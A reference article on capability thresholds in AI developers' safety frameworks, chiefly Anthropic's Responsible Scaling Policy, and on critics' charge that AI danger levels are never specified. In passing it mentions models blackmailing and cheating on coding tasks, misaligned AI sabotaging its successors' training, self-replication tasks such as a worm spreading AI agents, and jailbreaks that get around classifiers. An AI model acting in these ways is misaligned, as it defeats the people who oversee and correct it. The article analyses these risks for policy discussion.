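# Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks as named danger levels

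## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which an AI developer says it will apply stronger protections to its models. One example is the ability to help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. Developers have published such thresholds since 2023 in policies called safety frameworks. A safety framework states which abilities the developer considers potentially catastrophic, how it will look for them and what it will do if it finds them.

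Critics of arguments about AI risk object that nobody specifies how capable a system would have to be before it became dangerous, and that the supposed danger point moves whenever a new model arrives. Readers can check this objection against the published thresholds by asking whether developers have named a danger level, and whether a developer has moved that level when it later rewords a threshold or changes what it promised to do on reaching one.

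Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its policy's third edition. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks as of March 2026. Anthropic still describes its own framework as voluntary, but Williams and Freund regard the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

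### Threshold, test and protection

Anthropic's original RSP was based on the if-then commitment, under which a developer introduces a stated, stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. Anthropic chose this form because it was writing rules for risks that did not yet exist. In 2023 language models were essentially chat interfaces, and the company expected later models to gain abilities that would create new dangers. People who disagree about whether models will ever reach a given level can still agree on what should happen if they do. Anthropic also hoped that the commitment would make its own staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

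A capability threshold is like the mark on a riverbank in a town's flood plan. The town watches a gauge and closes a barrier when the water reaches the mark. In a safety framework, the developer's tests are the gauge and the safeguards are the barrier. But the tests are less direct than a river gauge, because a threshold usually describes something people could do in the world with a model's help, and no developer can let them do it to find out. The developer has to infer the answer from substitutes, which at Anthropic have ranged from quick tests of biological knowledge to a long trial in a working laboratory.

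Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists thresholds in a table. The first row covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and then use them. The description doesn't include a test score, so someone has to judge whether a given set of results amounts to "significantly help".

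Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to a reader who owns the textbook. Uplift therefore depends on what people can already use without the model. If a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, it could find a small uplift every time, even if the total uplift had become large. For its threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

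Test results can support a rule-out (a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold), indicate that the model has reached the threshold, or be inconclusive. In the October 2024 edition of its policy, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so a lack of proof of danger no longer justified keeping the existing protections. In May 2025, after inconclusive results, the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

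The protections address misuse of the product by customers and theft of the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Anthropic relies mainly on classifiers to prevent misuse. These are separate AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass them under access controls. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards, and has its own testers try to do the same. In October 2024, Anthropic described a plan for a classifier that would update its score as the model wrote each piece of an answer, followed by slower and more expensive checks. To protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic also planned to require more than one person to authorise access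 to them and to plant fake weights on its systems as bait for intruders.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic grades its protections in AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for its early models, and ASL-3 is a stricter set of protections that it first activated in May 2025. The company defined these two levels in considerable detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, it later explained, the right safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

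The meaning of "ASL" has changed, which can make older texts confusing. In version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, the term referred to both models and safeguards, so calling a system an ASL-3 model was a claim about how dangerous it was. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" only for groups of technical and operational safeguards, and introduced "Capability Threshold" for the ability that calls for them. Its stated purpose was to tie safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in the same month as the Claude Opus 4 decision, follows the newer usage.

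Since then, a model "under ASL-3" has been one that Anthropic protects with ASL-3 safeguards, whether or not it has crossed a threshold. A developer can adopt the protections as a precaution and keep them in place while it debates the evidence. In the current edition of its framework, Anthropic uses ASLs only for the protections on existing models and no longer to specify what future models will need.

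### The harms that the thresholds cover

The thresholds deal with a short list of possible catastrophes:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** A model could help people with basic technical training make a weapon that already exists. This is the non-novel weapons threshold, which Anthropic labelled CBRN-3 in older texts and CB-1 in newer ones.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A model could stand in for the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. This is the novel weapons threshold, or CB-2.
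- **Misaligned AI.** A model with wide access to sensitive systems, and with aims that its developers did not intend, could commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how the company trains its successors.
- **Automated AI research.** AI could replace a developer's researchers or dramatically speed up their work, so that every other danger on the list arrives sooner.
- **Cyberattack.** A model could help attackers break into computer systems, or do so by itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for this harm.

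Anthropic has never made cyberattacks a formal category in its policy, although Williams and Freund note that earlier editions listed them as a capability under "active assessment". The company does test its models' hacking skills, but its published account of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, lists those tests separately from the ones its policy requires.

Automated research differs from the other entries because faster progress does not in itself harm anyone. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains the worry as a loop, usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). If AI does a large share of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and does still more of the work, and each round leaves less time to verify that the new model is safe before it helps build another.

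Anthropic treats the automated R&D threshold as met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second concerns the pace of progress and has several conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend, if it continues, must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

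"Double the rate" here means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate brings roughly 81-fold growth, not 18-fold. Doubling each researcher's output does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

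On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported two days later that Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### System cards and Risk Reports

Developers publish their verdicts mainly in system cards, which accompany the release of a model and describe what the developer tested and found. Besides the tests that the RSP calls for, the card for Claude Mythos Preview covers hacking skills, the model's alignment and its possible welfare. Outsiders can also see in a card how a developer applied a threshold to a particular model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background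 synthesise a known weapon, but fell short of CB-2.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has also had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of the company's public models, and any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those in earlier reports. It includes test results, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and the reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also discuss whether it believes it has crossed the thresholds.

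Much of a Risk Report is argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its case on misaligned AI as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. A reader who rejects one claim can see which part of the conclusion depends on it.

Anthropic writes both kinds of document itself, and each Risk Report is approved by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Outside review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to assess it. Anthropic can invite review in other cases, as it did for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*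 (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

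### Versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic calls the RSP a "living document" and has revised it repeatedly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors. Under the current rules Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. The versions and their effective dates are:

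- Version 1.0: September 19, 2023
- Version 2.0: October 15, 2024
- Version 2.1: March 31, 2025
- Version 2.2: May 14, 2025
- Version 3.0: February 24, 2026
- Version 3.1: April 2, 2026
- Version 3.2: April 29, 2026
- Version 3.3: May 26, 2026
- Version 3.4: July 8, 2026

Four versions appeared in the first twenty months and none in the following nine. Five more came out in less than five months of 2026. Version 3.4 was still in force in mid-November 2026. At that time, the latest dated entry Zinner found on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report.

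## The case that AI danger levels are never specified

The complaint that nobody says how capable an AI would have to be to be dangerous is older than the published thresholds. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, invests in AI companies, made it in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the firm's website on June 6, 2023 (Guzman, 2023). Anthropic published the first safety framework 15 weeks later.

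Andreessen was answering people who fear that AI will decide to kill humanity. He thinks they make a category error, because software is not alive and has no goals. He also calls their argument unscientific. They tell him he must accept precautions, which in some proposals go as far as a ban on AI development, because he cannot rule out a catastrophe. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" He says they usually answer only that he can't prove it won't happen.

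Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made a related charge almost two and a half years later in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments meant to help AI automate people's jobs. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's training methods will give AI systems aims very different from human ones, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are more powerful than people.

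Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory predicting a hostile superintelligence also predict something about weaker systems, so that people can test it before a superintelligence exists. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare the argument to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies are consistent with such a plot, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

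Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and say that their theory predicts them. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviours look human, not alien, and so count against the theory. That reply is inconsistent with the charge that no evidence could contradict the theory. The charge is more convincing as a description of how Yudkowsky and Soares treat surprises. According to Barnett and colleagues, the two did not foresee that capable language models would be easy to make friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had always allowed for it.

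Critics often confuse the complaint that the danger level is missing with the complaint that it keeps moving, but the two need different evidence. Andreessen makes the first complaint. Barnett and colleagues come closer to the second, although they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of adjusting how a theory is read, not a level of capability. A critic can't easily make both complaints against the same person, because nobody can show that an unstated level has moved.

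### Why a vague or moving level would be a fault

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out something observable. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by a particular amount, and astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, whose followers could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies saving one. People can't use a theory that fits either outcome to predict which will happen. Popper also objected when a theory's followers reinterpreted it to escape a failed prediction, a kind of repair that Imre Lakatos later analysed as ad hoc change.

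A simple example shows both faults. Suppose that a single score measured capability, and that developers had released models scoring 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 without any disaster. These releases would refute the claim that any model scoring 4 or more will cause a disaster, but not the claim that AI becomes dangerous at some level, because someone who holds the second claim can always place the level above the latest score. If someone who held the first claim then raised the level to 6, only because the earlier models did no harm, that claim would become as safe from refutation as the vague one.

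Real warnings are harder to test than this, even when they come with a stated level. Someone who thinks a model at level 4 has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe still expects no catastrophe 19 times out of 20. And if the developer adds protections at level 4, people would predict no disaster whether or not they were worried about the model. A stated level makes it easier to check whether a model has a particular ability, but finding the ability doesn't show whether it would have led to a catastrophe without the protections.

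### The specification test

The critics' questions imply conditions that a danger level would have to meet. No critic has published them as a list, and the specification test is this reference's own summary of what they ask for:

1. Someone states the level in advance. Barnett and colleagues object to a theory that explains data only after the fact, and a level that a developer names after seeing the results would have the same defect.
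2. The level concerns the danger claimed. Andreessen gives separate answers to the fear that AI will kill everyone, the fear that its output will ruin society and the fear that it will take all the jobs. A level for one of these dangers would not tell him when to expect another.
3. Other people can check whether a model has reached it. This is the practical content of Andreessen's request for a testable hypothesis.
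4. Action follows when a model reaches it. Andreessen distrusts people who build AI while warning about it, and advises readers to watch what they do and not what they say.

The four conditions determine whether people can argue about a danger level, but a level that meets them all could still be in the wrong place. A developer might name an ability clearly, test for it openly and act on the result, even though the ability would never have led to a disaster.

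### GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous to release"

The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and did not release in full until November. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a passage with a page or more of coherent writing, although it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

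OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the trained model, training code and data, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

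In May OpenAI adopted a policy it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the policy, explains that time between releases would let researchers weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI published four model sizes over nine months.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
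| February | 124 million parameters | Fears of fake news, impersonation and spam |
| May | 355 million | A higher risk of misuse than with the smallest version, but a much lower one than with the largest |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

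OpenAI did not at any stage name a level at which it would hold a model back. In May it listed factors it had considered, such as how easily people could use each model size to produce coherent text, how soon others would replicate it and how much demand there was for good uses. It gave no value for any of these factors that would have decided whether to release a model. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could change its plan to release the largest model, but it did not specify which findings or how much malicious use would do so.

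The November figures show how OpenAI made release decisions without a specified danger level. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain between the last two, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to release the largest model. It had already released the middle version, which scored 0.65 points higher than the one before. OpenAI was comparing each model with the previous one, without a fixed baseline, and had not announced a score at which it would withhold a model.

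OpenAI came close to a numerical standard on one point. In August it said that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. It released the model anyway, which broke no promise because it had never made detection a condition of release.

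EFF, a digital-rights group, wrote in February 2019 that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Opinion remained divided. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, describes both the debate that staged release caused and later recommendations to use it.

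Later accounts simplified the episode. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, published in 2026, says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release". That phrase does not appear in the February announcement or the three updates that followed. The Decoder also reports that some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt, and that the feared harms never materialised, probably in part because similar models had become available by then.

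In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited GPT-2 in accusing Anthropic of repeating a routine. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and then, Marcus complained, it added some guardrails and sold access to anyone. This is the plainest form of the complaint that developers move their danger levels, but the facts only partly support it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had said from the start that it would make models of this class widely available once it had developed safeguards for them. Anthropic also published evidence of the hacking ability. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the previous model produced two. The facts better support a different complaint, that the danger level was missing. Anthropic's policy has no threshold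 for cyberattack, so outsiders could not check either the restriction or the release against a published level.

OpenAI stated no danger level in advance for GPT-2, so the case fails the first condition of the specification test and is poor evidence that anyone moved a level. It also has little bearing on the fear of extinction that Andreessen was attacking, because OpenAI was worried about spam and disinformation.

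### Replies to the charge of unfalsifiability

Some of the most direct replies appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites used by many people who worry about AI risk. One reply is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Before telescopes, nobody could check whether the planets were worlds like the Earth, but they were. This is a reason not to dismiss the claim, but it isn't evidence for it. Some writers who take the risk seriously agree with Barnett and colleagues that the case for likely extinction has little empirical evidence behind it, which makes great confidence in it hard to justify.

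Another reply is that if nobody can now test the claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, nobody can test the claim that it won't. Andreessen says that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, and he names no observation that would change his mind. On this view, a prediction is testable only against a rival that predicts something else. People who expected powerful AI soon could test their view against people who expected none, but two people who both expect powerful AI and disagree only about how it ends may make the same forecasts until very late. This reply concedes a good deal to Barnett and colleagues. They too expect AI systems that can resist control in some circumstances, so present evidence may favour neither side on the question that divides them from Yudkowsky and Soares.

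A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues defended reasoning from logic. The commenter argued that some dangerous behaviours will not appear until systems are very capable, or will be trivial to counter before then. If a person can already devise a strategy by which an AI could deceive its trainers, the commenter reasoned, that is enough reason to worry that a more capable AI will find it. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, sceptics dismiss the experiment as artificial. That complaint is fair where critics ask for evidence and then reject any that comes from a laboratory. But the argument still leaves open how capable a system must be before these behaviours appear.

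A different commenter disputed how much credit Yudkowsky's institute deserves for foreseeing the failures of current models. Researchers had described a similar failure in 1998, when a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because they rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Someone who predicts that AI systems will exploit badly designed rewards is therefore repeating a known result. Ordinary engineering experience leads to the same prediction, so its confirmation does not favour a theory of catastrophe.

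Commenters on the same page also proposed bets to settle the matter. One offered to bet up to $10,000 against the early arrival of transformative AI. Another pointed out that an ordinary bet is worthless to a pessimist, who would win only when money no longer mattered, and suggested taking $1,000 in 2026 and repaying $2,000, adjusted for interest, in 2035. Such a bet has a date and a clear result, which most of the argument lacks. But it only tests predictions about when AI will transform the world, and leaves open which ability would make AI dangerous.

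Defenders answer the complaint that the danger level keeps moving by distinguishing a call for caution at some level from a prediction of disaster there. A town can close its flood barrier whenever the river reaches a certain mark without predicting a flood each time. Defenders add that critics who speak of past false alarms seldom cite a specific forecast that failed. They concede that some campaigners proposed strict rules for models no larger than those already in public use, and that this gave critics examples to cite.

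One reader of the EA Forum copy defended not specifying a danger level. The reader followed Yudkowsky and Soares, who divide the future into a "before" and an "after", and argued that people should not expect to know where the point of no return lies and should stop well short of it. The reader gave up on answering Andreessen's question about the danger zone as he asked it. But people who mean to stop short of an unknown point still have to choose where to stop, and they can state that choice in advance.

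## The case that developers' thresholds do specify them

The designers of capability thresholds wanted AI developers to choose a stopping point publicly, before they had a dangerous model to argue about. METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and advised Anthropic on its first policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), posted a week after that policy, METR asked each developer to state which "specific observations about dangerous capabilities" would make it unsafe to keep building more capable models. It also asked each developer to explain how it would catch early warning signs, how outsiders could verify that it kept its commitments, and whether it would pause if its protections fell behind. A developer that did all this would meet most of the specification test.

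Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, defended it at length in 2024 while a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He disclosed in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He later joined Anthropic and, according to Williams and Freund, led the development of version 3.0 of its policy.

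### Why name a level before any model reaches it

Karnofsky's main argument is that dangerous abilities could appear quickly, while the protections against them may take a long time to build. When he wrote the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), users could talk a model out of almost any restriction with certain patterns of dialogue, and nobody knew when developers would solve that problem. A company that starts work on such problems only when it has a dangerous model will probably finish too late. If it has named the danger level, it can forecast when its models will reach it and hire accordingly. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

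Karnofsky argues that if a developer can easily remove a risk, it should do so at once and needs no threshold. He reserves thresholds, or "tripwires", for dangers that could do enormous damage and would be difficult to protect against. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of costing more than $10 billion. The damage also had to stay high after people reacted to early incidents. AI-assisted fraud might fail that condition, because banks could improve their fraud detection after the first losses.

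He arrived at six tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, and one each for persuasion and automated AI research. He offered them as a sketch and acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of these threats. He also observed that companies had given little explanation of how they chose their thresholds. Outsiders could read the thresholds but had little basis for judging whether they were set in the right place.

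An advance commitment can also appeal to people who disagree about when the ability will arrive, because those who think it is imminent can expect strong protections soon, while those who think it is decades away can expect little more than tests. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), a researcher at Anthropic, complained that campaigners for an immediate halt to AI development were making nebulous demands, whereas a scaling policy was a specific proposal that people could support.

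### The ASL-3 definition of 2023

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set out how laboratories must handle dangerous organisms. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas Anthropic had to describe systems that nobody had built. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". It did not yet define ASL-4, but promised to do so before it trained an ASL-3 model.

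A model could qualify as ASL-3 in either of two ways. One concerned misuse: "Access to the model would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". The model might do this by spreading abilities to more people, cutting costs or opening up new methods of attack. The other concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold for this at passing half of a set of tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. One sample task was to build a simple worm that would spread AI agents across a network of poorly protected machines.

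Anthropic gave no such number for the misuse condition, but it defined several of the terms. It used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. It measured the increase in risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, since every developer could otherwise excuse its own model by pointing to the others. A model that declined dangerous requests could still meet the condition, because a thief could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost.

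Anthropic also attached requirements to the definition. Before training an ASL-3 model, it had to secure its systems well enough that terrorists and criminal groups were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it had to have leading experts test the model and find that they could not get seriously dangerous help from it. If the company could not meet these standards in time, it had to pause, and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

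Anthropic published this definition on September 19, 2023, and first activated ASL-3 protections 20 months later, in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. By then it had rewritten the threshold as CBRN-3, but it had already described both the danger and the protections in 2023, when its best model, Claude 2, was still at ASL-2. Critics who say that nobody names a danger level until a model has reached it are therefore wrong about this case.

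The numerical condition on self-copying made the danger level easier to check, but it lasted only 13 months as a trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic changed it to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, because it no longer believed that those abilities, at the level it had chosen, called for ASL-3.

### The non-novel weapons threshold, part by part

The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons combines several judgments, and Anthropic has fixed some of them much more firmly than others. The table draws on versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.4 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. For comparison, it includes a worked example with illustrative figures from Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments.

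| Part | Anthropic's wording | Karnofsky's example | Fixed or left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A college-educated person without deep relevant expertise | Mostly fixed |
| Time and money | Up to one year, and funding of no stated amount (2025) | Perhaps six months and $50,000 | Time fixed, money open |
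| Task | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Produce and release a weapon | Mostly fixed |
| Comparison point | Online resources of 2023 (2025) | A similar group without the model | Fixed in words, hard to measure |
| Size of the help | "Significantly" | For instance, a greater than 10% chance of success | Judgment |
| Scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" (2026) | Left open, with COVID-19 as a reference point | Judgment |

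The actor is the most clearly specified part of the threshold. A researcher could recruit people who fit the description, and would know that a trial with trained virologists would not test this threshold. The description also distinguishes this threshold from the one for new weapons, where the people seeking help are a well-funded team with recent doctorates.

The task is nearly as clear, except that Anthropic's 2025 policy was inconsistent about whether a model had to help with every stage. In the summary table, Anthropic described help to create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them. In the appendix it wrote "obtaining, producing, or deploying", so help with a single stage would be enough. A model that was good at planning production but useless at dispersal could fall below the threshold under the table's wording and above it under the appendix's. Under that policy, the chief executive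 or the Responsible Scaling Officer settled unintended ambiguities, and the company aimed to clear them up in its next update. Version 3.4 uses "and deploy".

Anthropic conceded that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice, and it is difficult to limit a control group to what was on the internet that year. Version 3.4 gives a comparison point for new weapons but none in the entry for known weapons.

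"Significantly" is much vaguer. Suppose 100 teams of determined novices each spent a year trying to make a weapon, and one would succeed with the resources of 2023 and three with a model's help. The model would triple the number of successful teams, which sounds significant, but each team's chance of success would be only 3%, well short of the 10% in Karnofsky's example. Anthropic has not said publicly which of these measures it would use, or what value would be high enough.

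Anthropic has a more exact version of its threshold that it does not publish. In a note to the 2025 policy, it wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, but that it kept a list of particular weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. It treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Secrecy is reasonable because the list could help an attacker, but it also prevents the public from checking a model against the list.

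Anthropic's policy has become less exact about the scale of harm. Its 2023 version gave figures for deaths and damage. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It deals separately with laws that set specific figures, such as California's SB 53.

Even an exact version of this threshold would concern mass killing by people who use AI as an adviser, so Andreessen could not use it to judge when to worry that AI itself might kill everyone. In 2023, METR suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause if its AI had the potential to cause human extinction, but it did not describe an ability by which anyone could recognise such a system.

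### Why the tests go off early

Anthropic wanted to detect a dangerous ability before training produced it, so in its first policy it designed its tests to trigger at a lower level of capability than the one it feared. It measured the gap in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train a model without any improvements in technique. The company aimed for a sixfold gap and committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

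Suppose a model first triggers a test at 100 units of effective compute, which puts the feared level at 600. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but the next round of tests would come by 396 units, when the model would trigger the test while still well below 600. If Anthropic had tested only after every tenfold increase, the model could have reached 990 units before the next round. Anthropic planned to catch models that had just triggered the test but were not yet dangerous, and then pause until the protections were ready.

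In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the factor of six because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin. It instead built in caution by placing the burden of proof on itself. Anthropic warned that models might spend a substantial period under stricter protections without being demonstrably close to the threshold.

A model could also reach the threshold without causing a disaster. The threshold describes what people could do with a model that had no safeguards. An attacker would have to want to kill large numbers of people, get past the developer's safeguards, obtain materials and avoid the police. Karnofsky points out that society could make such an attack infeasible even for someone with expert advice, for example by restricting DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order.

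A model that meets the threshold and does no harm therefore doesn't refute the claim that it was risky. But unlike the theories Popper complained about, which fit any outcome, the threshold depends on claims that people can test without waiting for an attack. One is that expert advice is what novices lack. Karnofsky describes an experiment in which some participants can message a human expert while they attempt safe laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of making a weapon, and others work without one. If the advice made no difference, a model that only matched that advice would be unlikely to make a difference either, and the threshold would lose much of its justification. This is close to the testable hypothesis that Andreessen asked for, although he was attacking claims about a different danger.

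METR worried about early-warning tests that would constantly raise false alarms. Anthropic planned for this in version 1.0 of its policy. If a model triggered a test but closer study showed that it was nowhere near ASL-3 risks, the company would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. To an outsider, this could look the same as raising the threshold to let a model through. The outsider would have to check whether Anthropic had changed only the test or also its description of the dangerous capability.

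### Who decides what counts as significant

A critic can accept the value of early warnings and still object that Anthropic named the kind of danger in 2023 but not the level. On this view, a word like "significantly" lets the developer wait to decide how much help is significant until it has seen the test results and knows how burdensome stricter protections would be.

Anthropic's own texts support the objection. Version 1.0 acknowledged disagreement about "what increase in risk is meaningful", and under version 2.2 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was far enough from a threshold. Williams and Freund report that one justification for the 2026 rewrite was that reaching higher thresholds would have required very burdensome measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.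 Karnofsky also wrote in December 2024 that company thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation, and gave the 2023 ASL-3 wording as one example.

The designers could reply that law and medicine also depend on such words. Juries decide whether a driver took reasonable care, and doctors decide whether an illness is severe enough to justify a risky operation. Governments have used similar language about AI. Karnofsky cites a US executive order from late 2023 on AI that could "substantially" lower the barrier to making weapons, and an international statement on AI that could "meaningfully assist" people who seek them.

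The comparison shows that a standard can be useful without a number, but also that the thresholds lack independent checks. A juror has no stake in the verdict, and earlier cases narrow the meaning of "reasonable". A patient can ask a second doctor to look at the same scan. Anthropic, by contrast, interprets its own standard, using evidence that it keeps partly private. The designers saw this problem, as METR expected outside audits and regulation to follow the voluntary policies, and Anthropic now writes that third parties would ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

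More exact wording would not have solved this problem, because a company that writes its own policy can also rewrite it. In the LessWrong comments on Karnofsky's 2026 essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender of the original policy maintained that its text had made the conditions for a pause very clear. A critic replied that the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, since they would otherwise change the policy. Karnofsky writes that he had a more modest hope, that a company would work hard on protections because falling short of a public standard would be embarrassing, even if the commitment was not ironclad. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments an error.

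A better defence of "significantly" is that the burden of proof can fall on the developer. If a developer must apply protections unless it can show that a model is clearly below the threshold, a vague word does not help it avoid them, because unclear cases count as crossings. Anthropic followed this rule in its decision on Claude Opus 4. The defence is weaker where protections are expensive, since the same executives decide whether a model is clearly below the threshold.

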